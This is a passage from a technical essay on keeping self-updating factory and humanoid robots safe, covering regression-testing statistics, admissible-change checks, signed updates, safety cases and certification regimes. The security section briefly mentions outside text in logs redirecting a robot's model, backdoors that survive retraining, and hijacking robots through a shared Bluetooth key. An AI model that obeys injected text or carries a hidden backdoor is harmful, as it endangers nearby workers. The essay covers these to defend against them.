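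Rolling back an update means restoring everything that changed, including the monitor's thresholds and any memories the robot wrote under the new version. Even then, the robot may not behave as it did before. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. If a dropped casting has bent the gripper, for example, the robot is no longer the one the old policy was trained for. While somebody investigates, the robot should therefore stop or move much more slowly, rather than run the old policy at full speed.

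### What the testing costs

Suppose the old version succeeds at a task 95% of the time and the maker wants to detect a fall to 90%. The number of trials for each version is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.90. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a drop. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The result is 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 trials. Thirty tasks need about 10,000 trials per version. At 30 seconds each, that takes 85 hours of robot time, not counting resetting the objects.

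Even this is a fairly lenient test, because it misses one in five real falls in performance. With thirty separate tests, an update that changed nothing would also fail at least one of them nearly 80% of the time. Limiting the risk of any false alarm to 5% across all thirty tasks raises the requirement to about 785 trials per task.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a humanoid that scans new terrain, reconstructs it in simulation and retrains its walking policy in under ten minutes. At that speed, an owner could change a robot's behaviour several times in a morning, but finding out what each change had done could take weeks.

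About ten trials per version can reveal a severe drop in performance, such as a fall in success rate from 95% to 50%. It therefore makes sense to start with ten trials per version on every task and reject the worst updates early.

Paired tests run both versions from the same starting positions. The number of pairs needed to detect a given difference depends on how often the versions disagree. If the old version alone succeeds in 6% of pairs and the new version alone in 1%, about 170 pairs are enough to detect the difference of five percentage points. Pairing helps only if both versions tend to fail from the same starting positions. If they failed independently, they would disagree in 14% of pairs and pairing would not reduce the number of trials. Testers also have to put each casting back in almost exactly the same place, which is easy in a simulator but tedious on a bench.

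Simulation can screen all thirty tasks overnight. If it flags five that may have become worse, testing those on the real robot takes 1,700 trials per version, or about 14 hours. This approach assumes that the simulator reproduces the faults the update caused. It would probably show an arm reaching for the wrong bin, but it could miss a grip that slips only on oily castings. Tasks that could injure somebody should be tested on the real robot regardless of the simulation results.

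A tester can also simulate each real trial from the same starting position and use the results to correct for an unusually easy or hard selection of scenes. If simulated and real outcomes correlate at r, and the simulator's average over many scenes is known precisely, the number of real trials needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.6 would save about a third of them. The benefit disappears if an update improves the robot's behaviour in the simulator but not in real trials, so the tester has to recheck the correlation for each version.

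Risk also adds up over repeated updates. Zhou and colleagues give the standard bound that the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances in each round. If every monthly update has up to a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the bound after three years is 36%. Trials of rejected updates count too, because a robot can injure a tester while running a policy that never reaches a factory.

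### Limits on how a robot may change itself

Nguyen and colleagues give a formal version of the release process. An "evolution operator" takes the robot's present state and its recent experience and proposes a new state. The robot may adopt the proposal only if it lies within an "admissible region", the set of changes that pass four checks:

- **Trust region:** the change is small enough to detect and reverse if it proves harmful.
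- **Verification:** the new state works safely in a simulator or a learned model of the world.
- **Monotonicity:** no protected safety skill gets worse.
- **Alignment:** the robot's goals still match what its operator and users want.

People stay outside this sequence and can pause it, restore an earlier state or forbid changes to certain parts. The trust region is also meant to shrink when the robot's model of itself is uncertain. After a gripper change, for example, the robot could make only small corrections to its grasps until it had gained experience with the new gripper.

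The protected safety cases in step 2 are for the monotonicity check. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces this check. The trust region is easier to implement but harder to interpret, because a small change in weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

They also propose four measures of how a robot changes over time. Suppose a new gripper cuts the example robot's success at loading castings from 95% to 60%, and three weekly updates raise it to 75%, 88% and 93%. Meanwhile, its success at sorting has fallen from a best score of 98% to 97%, at opening the machine's door has stayed at 95%, and at handing over a tool has fallen from 90% to 60%. One of the robot's last ten versions broke a protected safety limit.

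| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1 divided by the number of updates until performance is within a set margin of its old level (here 5%) | 1/3 |
| Forgetting rate | Average gap between each old skill's best past score and its present score | (1 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 10.3 points |
| Transient cost | Total shortfall from the change until recovery | 35 + 20 + 7 + 2 = 64 points |
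| Safety-regression rate | Share of update steps at which the robot is outside the admissible region | 1/10 |

Together these are more informative than a single success rate, which would show only the recovery to 93%. The forgetting rate hides the most worrying result, the 30-point fall in handovers, by averaging across skills, so an owner needs the score for each skill. It also overstates forgetting when tests are short. A skill with a steady 95% success rate will almost certainly score 100% at least once in ten tests of 20 trials, after which its usual 95% looks like forgetting. The safety-regression rate ignores severity, so it counts a slightly excessive speed the same as offering somebody a blade.

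A robot should forget some skills, such as its grasps for a gripper it no longer has, and its owner should remove these from the calculation. There is no benchmark for robots that change themselves, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as the most important gap in the field, so there are no comparable published scores on these measures.

### RoboSAPIENS and the extra step before adaptation

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project running from January 2024 to the end of 2026, tries to check adaptations while the robot is in service. It extends an established design for self-adapting software in which a program monitors the system, analyses problems, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. The project adds a step called Legitimate before execution. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), this step verifies and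 validates the proposed change against the relevant safety requirements.

With the example robot, the loop might work like this:

1. **Monitor:** with a plastic part in the gripper, the arm now takes 0.36 seconds to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.3.
2. **Analyse:** the software attributes the delay to worn brakes.
3. **Plan:** it proposes slowing the arm to 0.91 m/s, which brings the stopping distance back to 15 cm.
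4. **Legitimate:** a simulation recalculates the whole protective distance. Because the stop still takes longer than it used to, the robot needs 1.13 m instead of 1.09. The step rejects the plan, and the planner comes back with 0.87 m/s.
5. **Execute:** the robot adopts the new speed.

The simulation might rest on a false assumption, such as that the brakes have stopped wearing. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's progress report, describes a separate "trustworthiness checker" at the robot's controller that keeps checking the simulation's assumptions during operation.

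NTNU's *RoboSAPIENS* lists four industrial case studies: a robot that dismantles laptops, a fleet of mobile robots, a system that predicts a ship's motion, and a robot that assembles products beside people. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the ship and the mobile robots. Its software predicts the next movements and raises an alarm when its predictions look abnormal or uncertain. The AUC for recognising unfamiliar conditions reached 0.98 for the ship, on data from a training simulator, and 0.96 for the mobile robot, whose position readings contained added noise. But the software classified every mobile robot sample with confidence, which Isaku and colleagues say may be a sign of overconfidence.

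The assembly case combines separation monitoring with contact limits. All About Industries describes a camera system that tracks a worker's body as a three-dimensional skeleton. The robot slows down near a hand and much more near a head, and the system checks whether the arm could trap the person against something fixed. Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry* reports that robots can change strategy while a process is running, after tests on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings. It describes the findings as promising but gives no figures for speed, output or missed hazards.

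These results support the monitoring and analysis steps better than the Legitimate step. To judge the Legitimate step, a buyer would need to know how many unsafe changes it lets through and how many good ones it blocks. *UAMTERS* (2026) offers a way to approach the first question by planting faults in the robot's software and measuring how well a set of tests detects them. Tests that miss planted faults will probably miss real ones too. The project aims to demonstrate its technology only up to readiness level 4, laboratory validation, so its loop is a promising research design but cannot yet replace a tester.

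### Protecting the update itself

An attacker who can send a robot an update can change its behaviour without getting past its filter or manipulating its model. The basic protection is a digital signature. The maker calculates a short fingerprint of the update and signs it with a secret key, and the robot installs the update only if the signature matches. Changing a single byte makes the check fail. For a flexible robot, the signature should cover adapters, prompts, skills and calibration files as well as the control program. The signature proves where an update came from but not that it is safe, since a badly tested policy can also be validly signed.

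A robot that learns at work also makes changes to its behaviour that its maker has not signed. Zhou and colleagues warn that text in logs or other outside material can redirect a model that reads it, and that such text must never be able to change safety requirements or disable a stop. A practical rule is to let the robot's memory influence which approved skill it chooses, but not let that memory change speed limits or stop functions.

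Besides what the law requires makers to log, a useful version record identifies the weights, adapters, memory, calibration, monitor and filter that were active together, and the tests that covered them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists lost version history among the ways an agent's safety can deteriorate, along with hidden backdoors that survive later training. If investigators can't determine which adapter was active when an injury occurred, they can't tell which other robots need to stop.

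An attacker can install an old update with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Robots can guard against this by keeping a counter in protected hardware that only goes up, and refusing any version with a lower number. However, the counter also gets in the way of rolling back a bad release. Suppose version 8 has a security hole, and version 9 closes it but makes the robot drop castings. The maker should not send the robots back to version 8, but it can issue version 10, which combines version 8's policy with version 9's security fix. This is much quicker if the policy and the system software are separate packages, though the combination still needs its own test.

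Commercial robots have often lacked more basic protections. Security researchers have repeatedly found shared passwords, network commands that require no login and unauthenticated updates. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. The robots shared a built-in encryption key, so an attacker within radio range could take full control of one and use it to infect others nearby. In 2017, another team showed that an intruder could tamper with an industrial arm's calibration so that it moved incorrectly while its program looked normal.

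A separate safety controller limits what a hijacked policy can do, but only if the attacker cannot rewrite that controller through the same connection. Makers can require someone to turn a key on the robot before it accepts new safety software. This slows updates to a large fleet, but safety software should change far less often than a policy.

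## Keeping the safety argument valid after a change

After release tests on a new version, someone must still decide whether the results, together with older measurements and calculations, justify letting the robot work beside people. An assurance case, or safety case, sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is safe enough for a given use. It links each piece of evidence to a claim, so an engineer can work out which claims have lost their support after a change.

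### A small example

Suppose the top claim is that the example robot is acceptably safe while it sorts 0.5 kg plastic parts at one bench with workers nearby. Three claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it can hit anybody | Stopping tests, the 1.09 m protective distance, scanner tests and the safety controller's failure-rate calculation | The arm carries at most 0.5 kg at up to 1 m/s, and people approach at up to 1.6 m/s |
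| Nothing the robot holds or drops can seriously injure anybody | Inspection of the parts, and a gripper test that includes a power failure | The bins contain only blunt parts of up to 0.5 kg |
| The learned policy seldom drops a part or triggers a protective stop | 300 test runs without either | The weights, instruction, bench, cameras and lighting stay the same |

The policy's behaviour matters even with a dependable stop, because every time the policy drives the arm towards a worker, the stop has another chance to fail. The safety case should also state how often this happens as a number, not just as "seldom". Three hundred runs in which the policy never drives the arm towards a worker support a rate of at most 1% per part.

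A real safety case would need more claims, such as one about tipping over, and a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. But this small example is enough to trace the effects of each change.

| Change | Arm stops in time | Load cannot seriously injure | Policy seldom causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg castings | False at the old settings, since the robot now needs 1.72 m. The scanner tests and failure-rate calculation survive. | False, because a casting is heavy and sharp | No evidence for castings. The sorting results survive. |
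| Handing over a cutter | Cannot apply, because the worker has to reach the tool. The failure-rate calculation survives. | False, because of the blade | No evidence |
| New policy weights | Survives if the stopping tests covered the fastest movements and worst postures the safety controller allows | Survives while the bins contain only approved parts | Unsupported until somebody repeats the test runs |

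For the castings, the integrator can keep much of the argument and supply new measurements. The handover needs a different argument, based on contact limits and a holder that exposes only the handle. The update leaves the top claim unchanged, but the old evidence about the policy no longer applies. If the safety case had relied on the policy to slow the robot near people, the update would also have undermined the claim about stopping. An owner who wants frequent updates should therefore ensure that the claims about preventing injury don't depend on the policy.

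### Published methods and standards

The University of York publishes one method for the learned component and another for the whole system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for the learned component. The developer defines the component's safety role, turns that role into measurable requirements, and collects evidence about data, training, verification and deployment. For a network that recognises people and triggers a stop, one requirement might limit how often it misses a person at 2 m.

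AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage, including tests in the complete system, for every later update. It also requires them to monitor the key assumptions during operation and reduce the risk if one fails. For example, if the network's safety evidence was gathered only in good light, the robot has to measure the light and slow down or stop when it gets dark.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full AMLAS process to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians, which produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. An update would not replace all of them, but new weights affect at least those on training, verification and deployment. AMLAS is mainly for models that finish learning before release, usually from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

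SACE, York's method for whole systems, reached version 1.1 in July 2026. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context. The second claim is especially useful for a flexible robot because it requires evidence that the robot recognises the boundary and has a low-risk strategy beyond it. The top claim covers the system's "entire operational life", but SACE's activities all take place before deployment, so an owner needs another method to maintain the safety case afterwards.

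UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that work without human supervision, mainly vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement announced the third and latest edition in March 2023 (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*). The standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe what the case looks like (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*). Its provisions for change include lifecycle processes, maintenance and safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check the case's claims during operation. A robot maker could borrow these provisions, although the standard was not designed around factory arms.

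Functional safety, the field that performance levels belong to, has its own documents on AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that detects people
- a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, as in the example robot
- AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, for instance by writing its code

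TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but cannot require a maker to reassess an update. The TS 22440 series is meant to supply requirements. It was still unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period closed on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The main one, IEC 61508, already requires engineers to analyse the impact of a modification and return to the development stages it affects. A modified learned safety function would therefore need reassessment, but engineers still lack finished rules on what evidence they need for new weights.

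### Using operating data to test the assumptions

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes managed by people, but an AI system may change too quickly for anyone to maintain its case by hand. A continuously maintained case uses data from the robot in operation to show when a claim needs review.

For the example robot, an engineer could track the stopping time, the speed at which people approach, and the number of protective stops per 1,000 parts. Each measurement has a threshold and a link to the claim it affects. If worn brakes raise the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.36 seconds, the protective distance grows from 1.09 to about 1.22 m. The claim that the arm stops in time is then false at the old settings, even though nobody has been hurt.

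Operating data can test assumptions much faster than they can test claims about rare injuries. For example, data from one shift can show that people walk past the bench at 2 m/s.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a process for keeping the safety argument valid. During design, engineers mark the claims that depend on monitoring or on evidence not yet available. When an update or a persistent alarm occurs, they reopen the affected claims and gather the model changes, logs and incident reports. They rank the claims by safety importance and the cost of new evidence, then choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each. Software can do part of this work.

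As with conditional safety certificates, though, the software can handle only what somebody wrote down, so it misses hazards nobody foresaw. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) partly helps by including "defeaters", recorded reasons why a claim might be wrong. From a defeater such as "oil may make castings slip", the owner would know to test the grip again when the supplier changes.

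The robot also has to stay safe during the review. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, says that the safety argument should never be invalid after deployment. This requires either thresholds that leave a margin before the safety limit or a robot that slows down automatically until someone has reviewed the claim.

For updates, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an argument that the new version is as safe as the previous one. This approach is practical, but it allows a gradual decline. If the tests cannot detect a one-point fall in the success rate, ten updates could each pass and leave the robot ten points worse. Also comparing every version with the originally approved one would expose the decline.

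### Measuring distance from a certified region

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, build a whole scheme around such a fixed reference, which they call delta management. Their company, Wybe Labs, has released the proposal as a draft for review. It treats the original approval as a region B of acceptable states, and compares the robot's present state S(t) with it:

Δ(t) = the smallest distance between S(t) and any point in B

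The distance is zero when a measurement falls inside the region. If the region includes stopping times up to 0.30 seconds and the robot now takes 0.36, the distance on that measurement is 0.06 seconds. If a robot exceeds the agreed tolerance, its operator must respond in a way agreed beforehand, though the robot has not necessarily failed.

The scheme tracks changes in the model, the robot's tested abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings. If the robot has changed, for example because its brakes have worn, the operator restricts what it may do, evaluates it again and, if necessary, suspends it. If the surroundings have gradually changed, the approved region is no longer a valid reference, so the operator has to recertify the robot for the new conditions or revise the conditions of use. Comparing the robot's current and past behaviour would not reveal the danger created by a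 change in its surroundings such as a new walkway beside its bench.

This distinction is useful, but Eide and Holt take it too far by making recertification an alternative to restricting the robot. Recertification could take weeks, during which workers would keep using the walkway. The owner should slow the robot in the meantime, even if the robot itself is unchanged. (A sudden departure from the approved conditions, such as a door opening into an uncleared area, does trigger an immediate safety response.)

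Two other rules seem sound. First, restrictions take effect automatically once evidence of a problem is confirmed, but only people can widen the robot's permission. Second, withdrawing permission is treated differently from stopping the robot, so a robot holding a casting would normally put it down before stopping.

Eide and Holt admit that nobody can measure the distance as a single number. In practice it is a list of indirect measurements, and they do not say how to combine them. For example, there is no obvious way to add 0.06 seconds of stopping time to a three-point fall in successful handovers. They also have no deployment data, tested thresholds or false-alarm rates. The scheme depends on Wybe Labs' own benchmark and authorisation system, so the company would gain if others adopted it.

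Each grant under that authorisation system, which *ARC* introduced in September, lets one robot do one class of task at one site. Robots with frozen weights or individually approved updates can earn more autonomy than robots that learn on site. For one illustrative grant, in an institution such as a hospital, the robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than one intervention per 400 hours. If the example robot's 40 tasks fell into ten classes with the same requirement, qualifying for all of them would take 4,000 hours, or a full year of work.

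### Change plans in medical-device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of AI medical devices agree on future changes before the first sale. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan contains the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then introduce the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

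The older system discouraged updates. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, report that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had been updated with new data. They say obsolete systems stay in use because re-approval is slow and expensive. Re-approval is probably not the only reason for so few updates, since many of the products had been on sale for only a few years. But delay is also a safety problem, because a robot that drops castings will keep dropping them until a better grip is approved.

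A plan can cover retraining, compatibility with new imaging equipment and small extensions of use, such as to another group of patients. It cannot cover a new intended use or changes that introduce new risks. For the example robot, a plan could cover an adapter that improves the grip on castings the maker has already approved, but not the first handover of a cutter. The analogy therefore fails for the frequent new tasks that make the robot flexible, although it works for changes in how the robot does approved tasks.

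A program that reads scans is also easier to test than a robot. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and compare both with known diagnoses. A robot's movements change what its cameras record next, so the maker cannot fully test a new policy on stored recordings and needs simulations and physical trials. A doctor can also check a suspicious diagnosis before acting on it, whereas a robot arm may hit somebody before anyone can check its planned movement.

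González and colleagues find that even for medical devices, neither the American nor the European rules define what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. The researchers want makers to decide beforehand what happens if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. A robot maker would face the same problem with an update that improves casting but worsens tool handovers. The maker can set limits only for tasks that have been named.

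A robot maker could voluntarily adopt the FDA's three-part structure, with a test set and a minimum acceptable result for each approved task. New tasks would be assessed separately. European machinery law leaves some room for this approach because a change the maker foresaw is not a substantial modification.

### Three positions on certification

**Learned parts should stay outside every safety function.** If the safety functions are conventional, the most important safety evidence stays valid when a model's weights change. Zheng and colleagues take nearly this position, arguing that a foundation model, a large model trained for many uses, should not be the trusted core of a machine and that engineers should put checkable boundaries around it. There is also little reason to trust current models with safety functions. Kube and colleagues used a language model, checked against expert judgements,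 to rate 324 robot models on 149 industrial criteria, and even the best model met only a fraction of them.

The strongest objection is that some protection depends on recognising things that conventional sensors cannot. A laser scanner, for example, cannot distinguish a cutter's blade from its handle. Zheng and colleagues' own design uses learned perception to build the scene description that other components check, so a check can work correctly and still give the wrong result if the perception is wrong. A strict ban on learned perception would avoid this problem, but the robot would have to give up some tasks or rely on equipment such as a special holder.

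*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes having a large model pass a short summary of the situation to a small module, which chooses the final action. The module is simple enough for engineers to identify large regions of inputs where its actions meet stated safety conditions, whatever summary it receives. Replacing the large model could therefore leave this safety evidence valid, but the module still needs correct safety signals, such as the distance to a person.

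**Certifying each released version** means that the evidence describes the version that runs. Hawkins and colleagues support a form of this in AMLAS, which requires the deployment stage to be repeated for every update but does not require an outside certifier. The main objection is delay, because testing thirty tasks for a five-point fall in success takes about 85 hours of robot time per version, and outside assessment would add to that. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of 35 European assessment bodies for medical devices offered an audit within a year. If machinery assessors became equally scarce, monthly updates would be impossible.

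One option is to certify the process that produces updates. The FDA does this for changes within an approved plan, and Eide and Holt propose a similar plan for robots that keep learning. This is much faster than certifying each update separately, and it rewards manufacturers for having good tests. But a good process can still release a bad version, because its tests miss some real drops in performance, and the worker beside the robot is exposed to that version even if most releases are safe. This objection is stronger when the plan has to cover tasks that nobody foresaw when it was written.

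The best choice depends on what harm a mistake in the component can cause. The example robot's basic stop should stay conventional, because comparing measured values with limits is enough. If a learned person detector triggers the stop, every version should be certified, since one missed person can lead directly to an injury and the detector need not change often. The policy can change under an approved plan if the claims about preventing injury do not depend on it. A handover that is safe only when the policy turns the blade away from the worker does not meet that condition, so each new version of the policy would need its own approval for that task.
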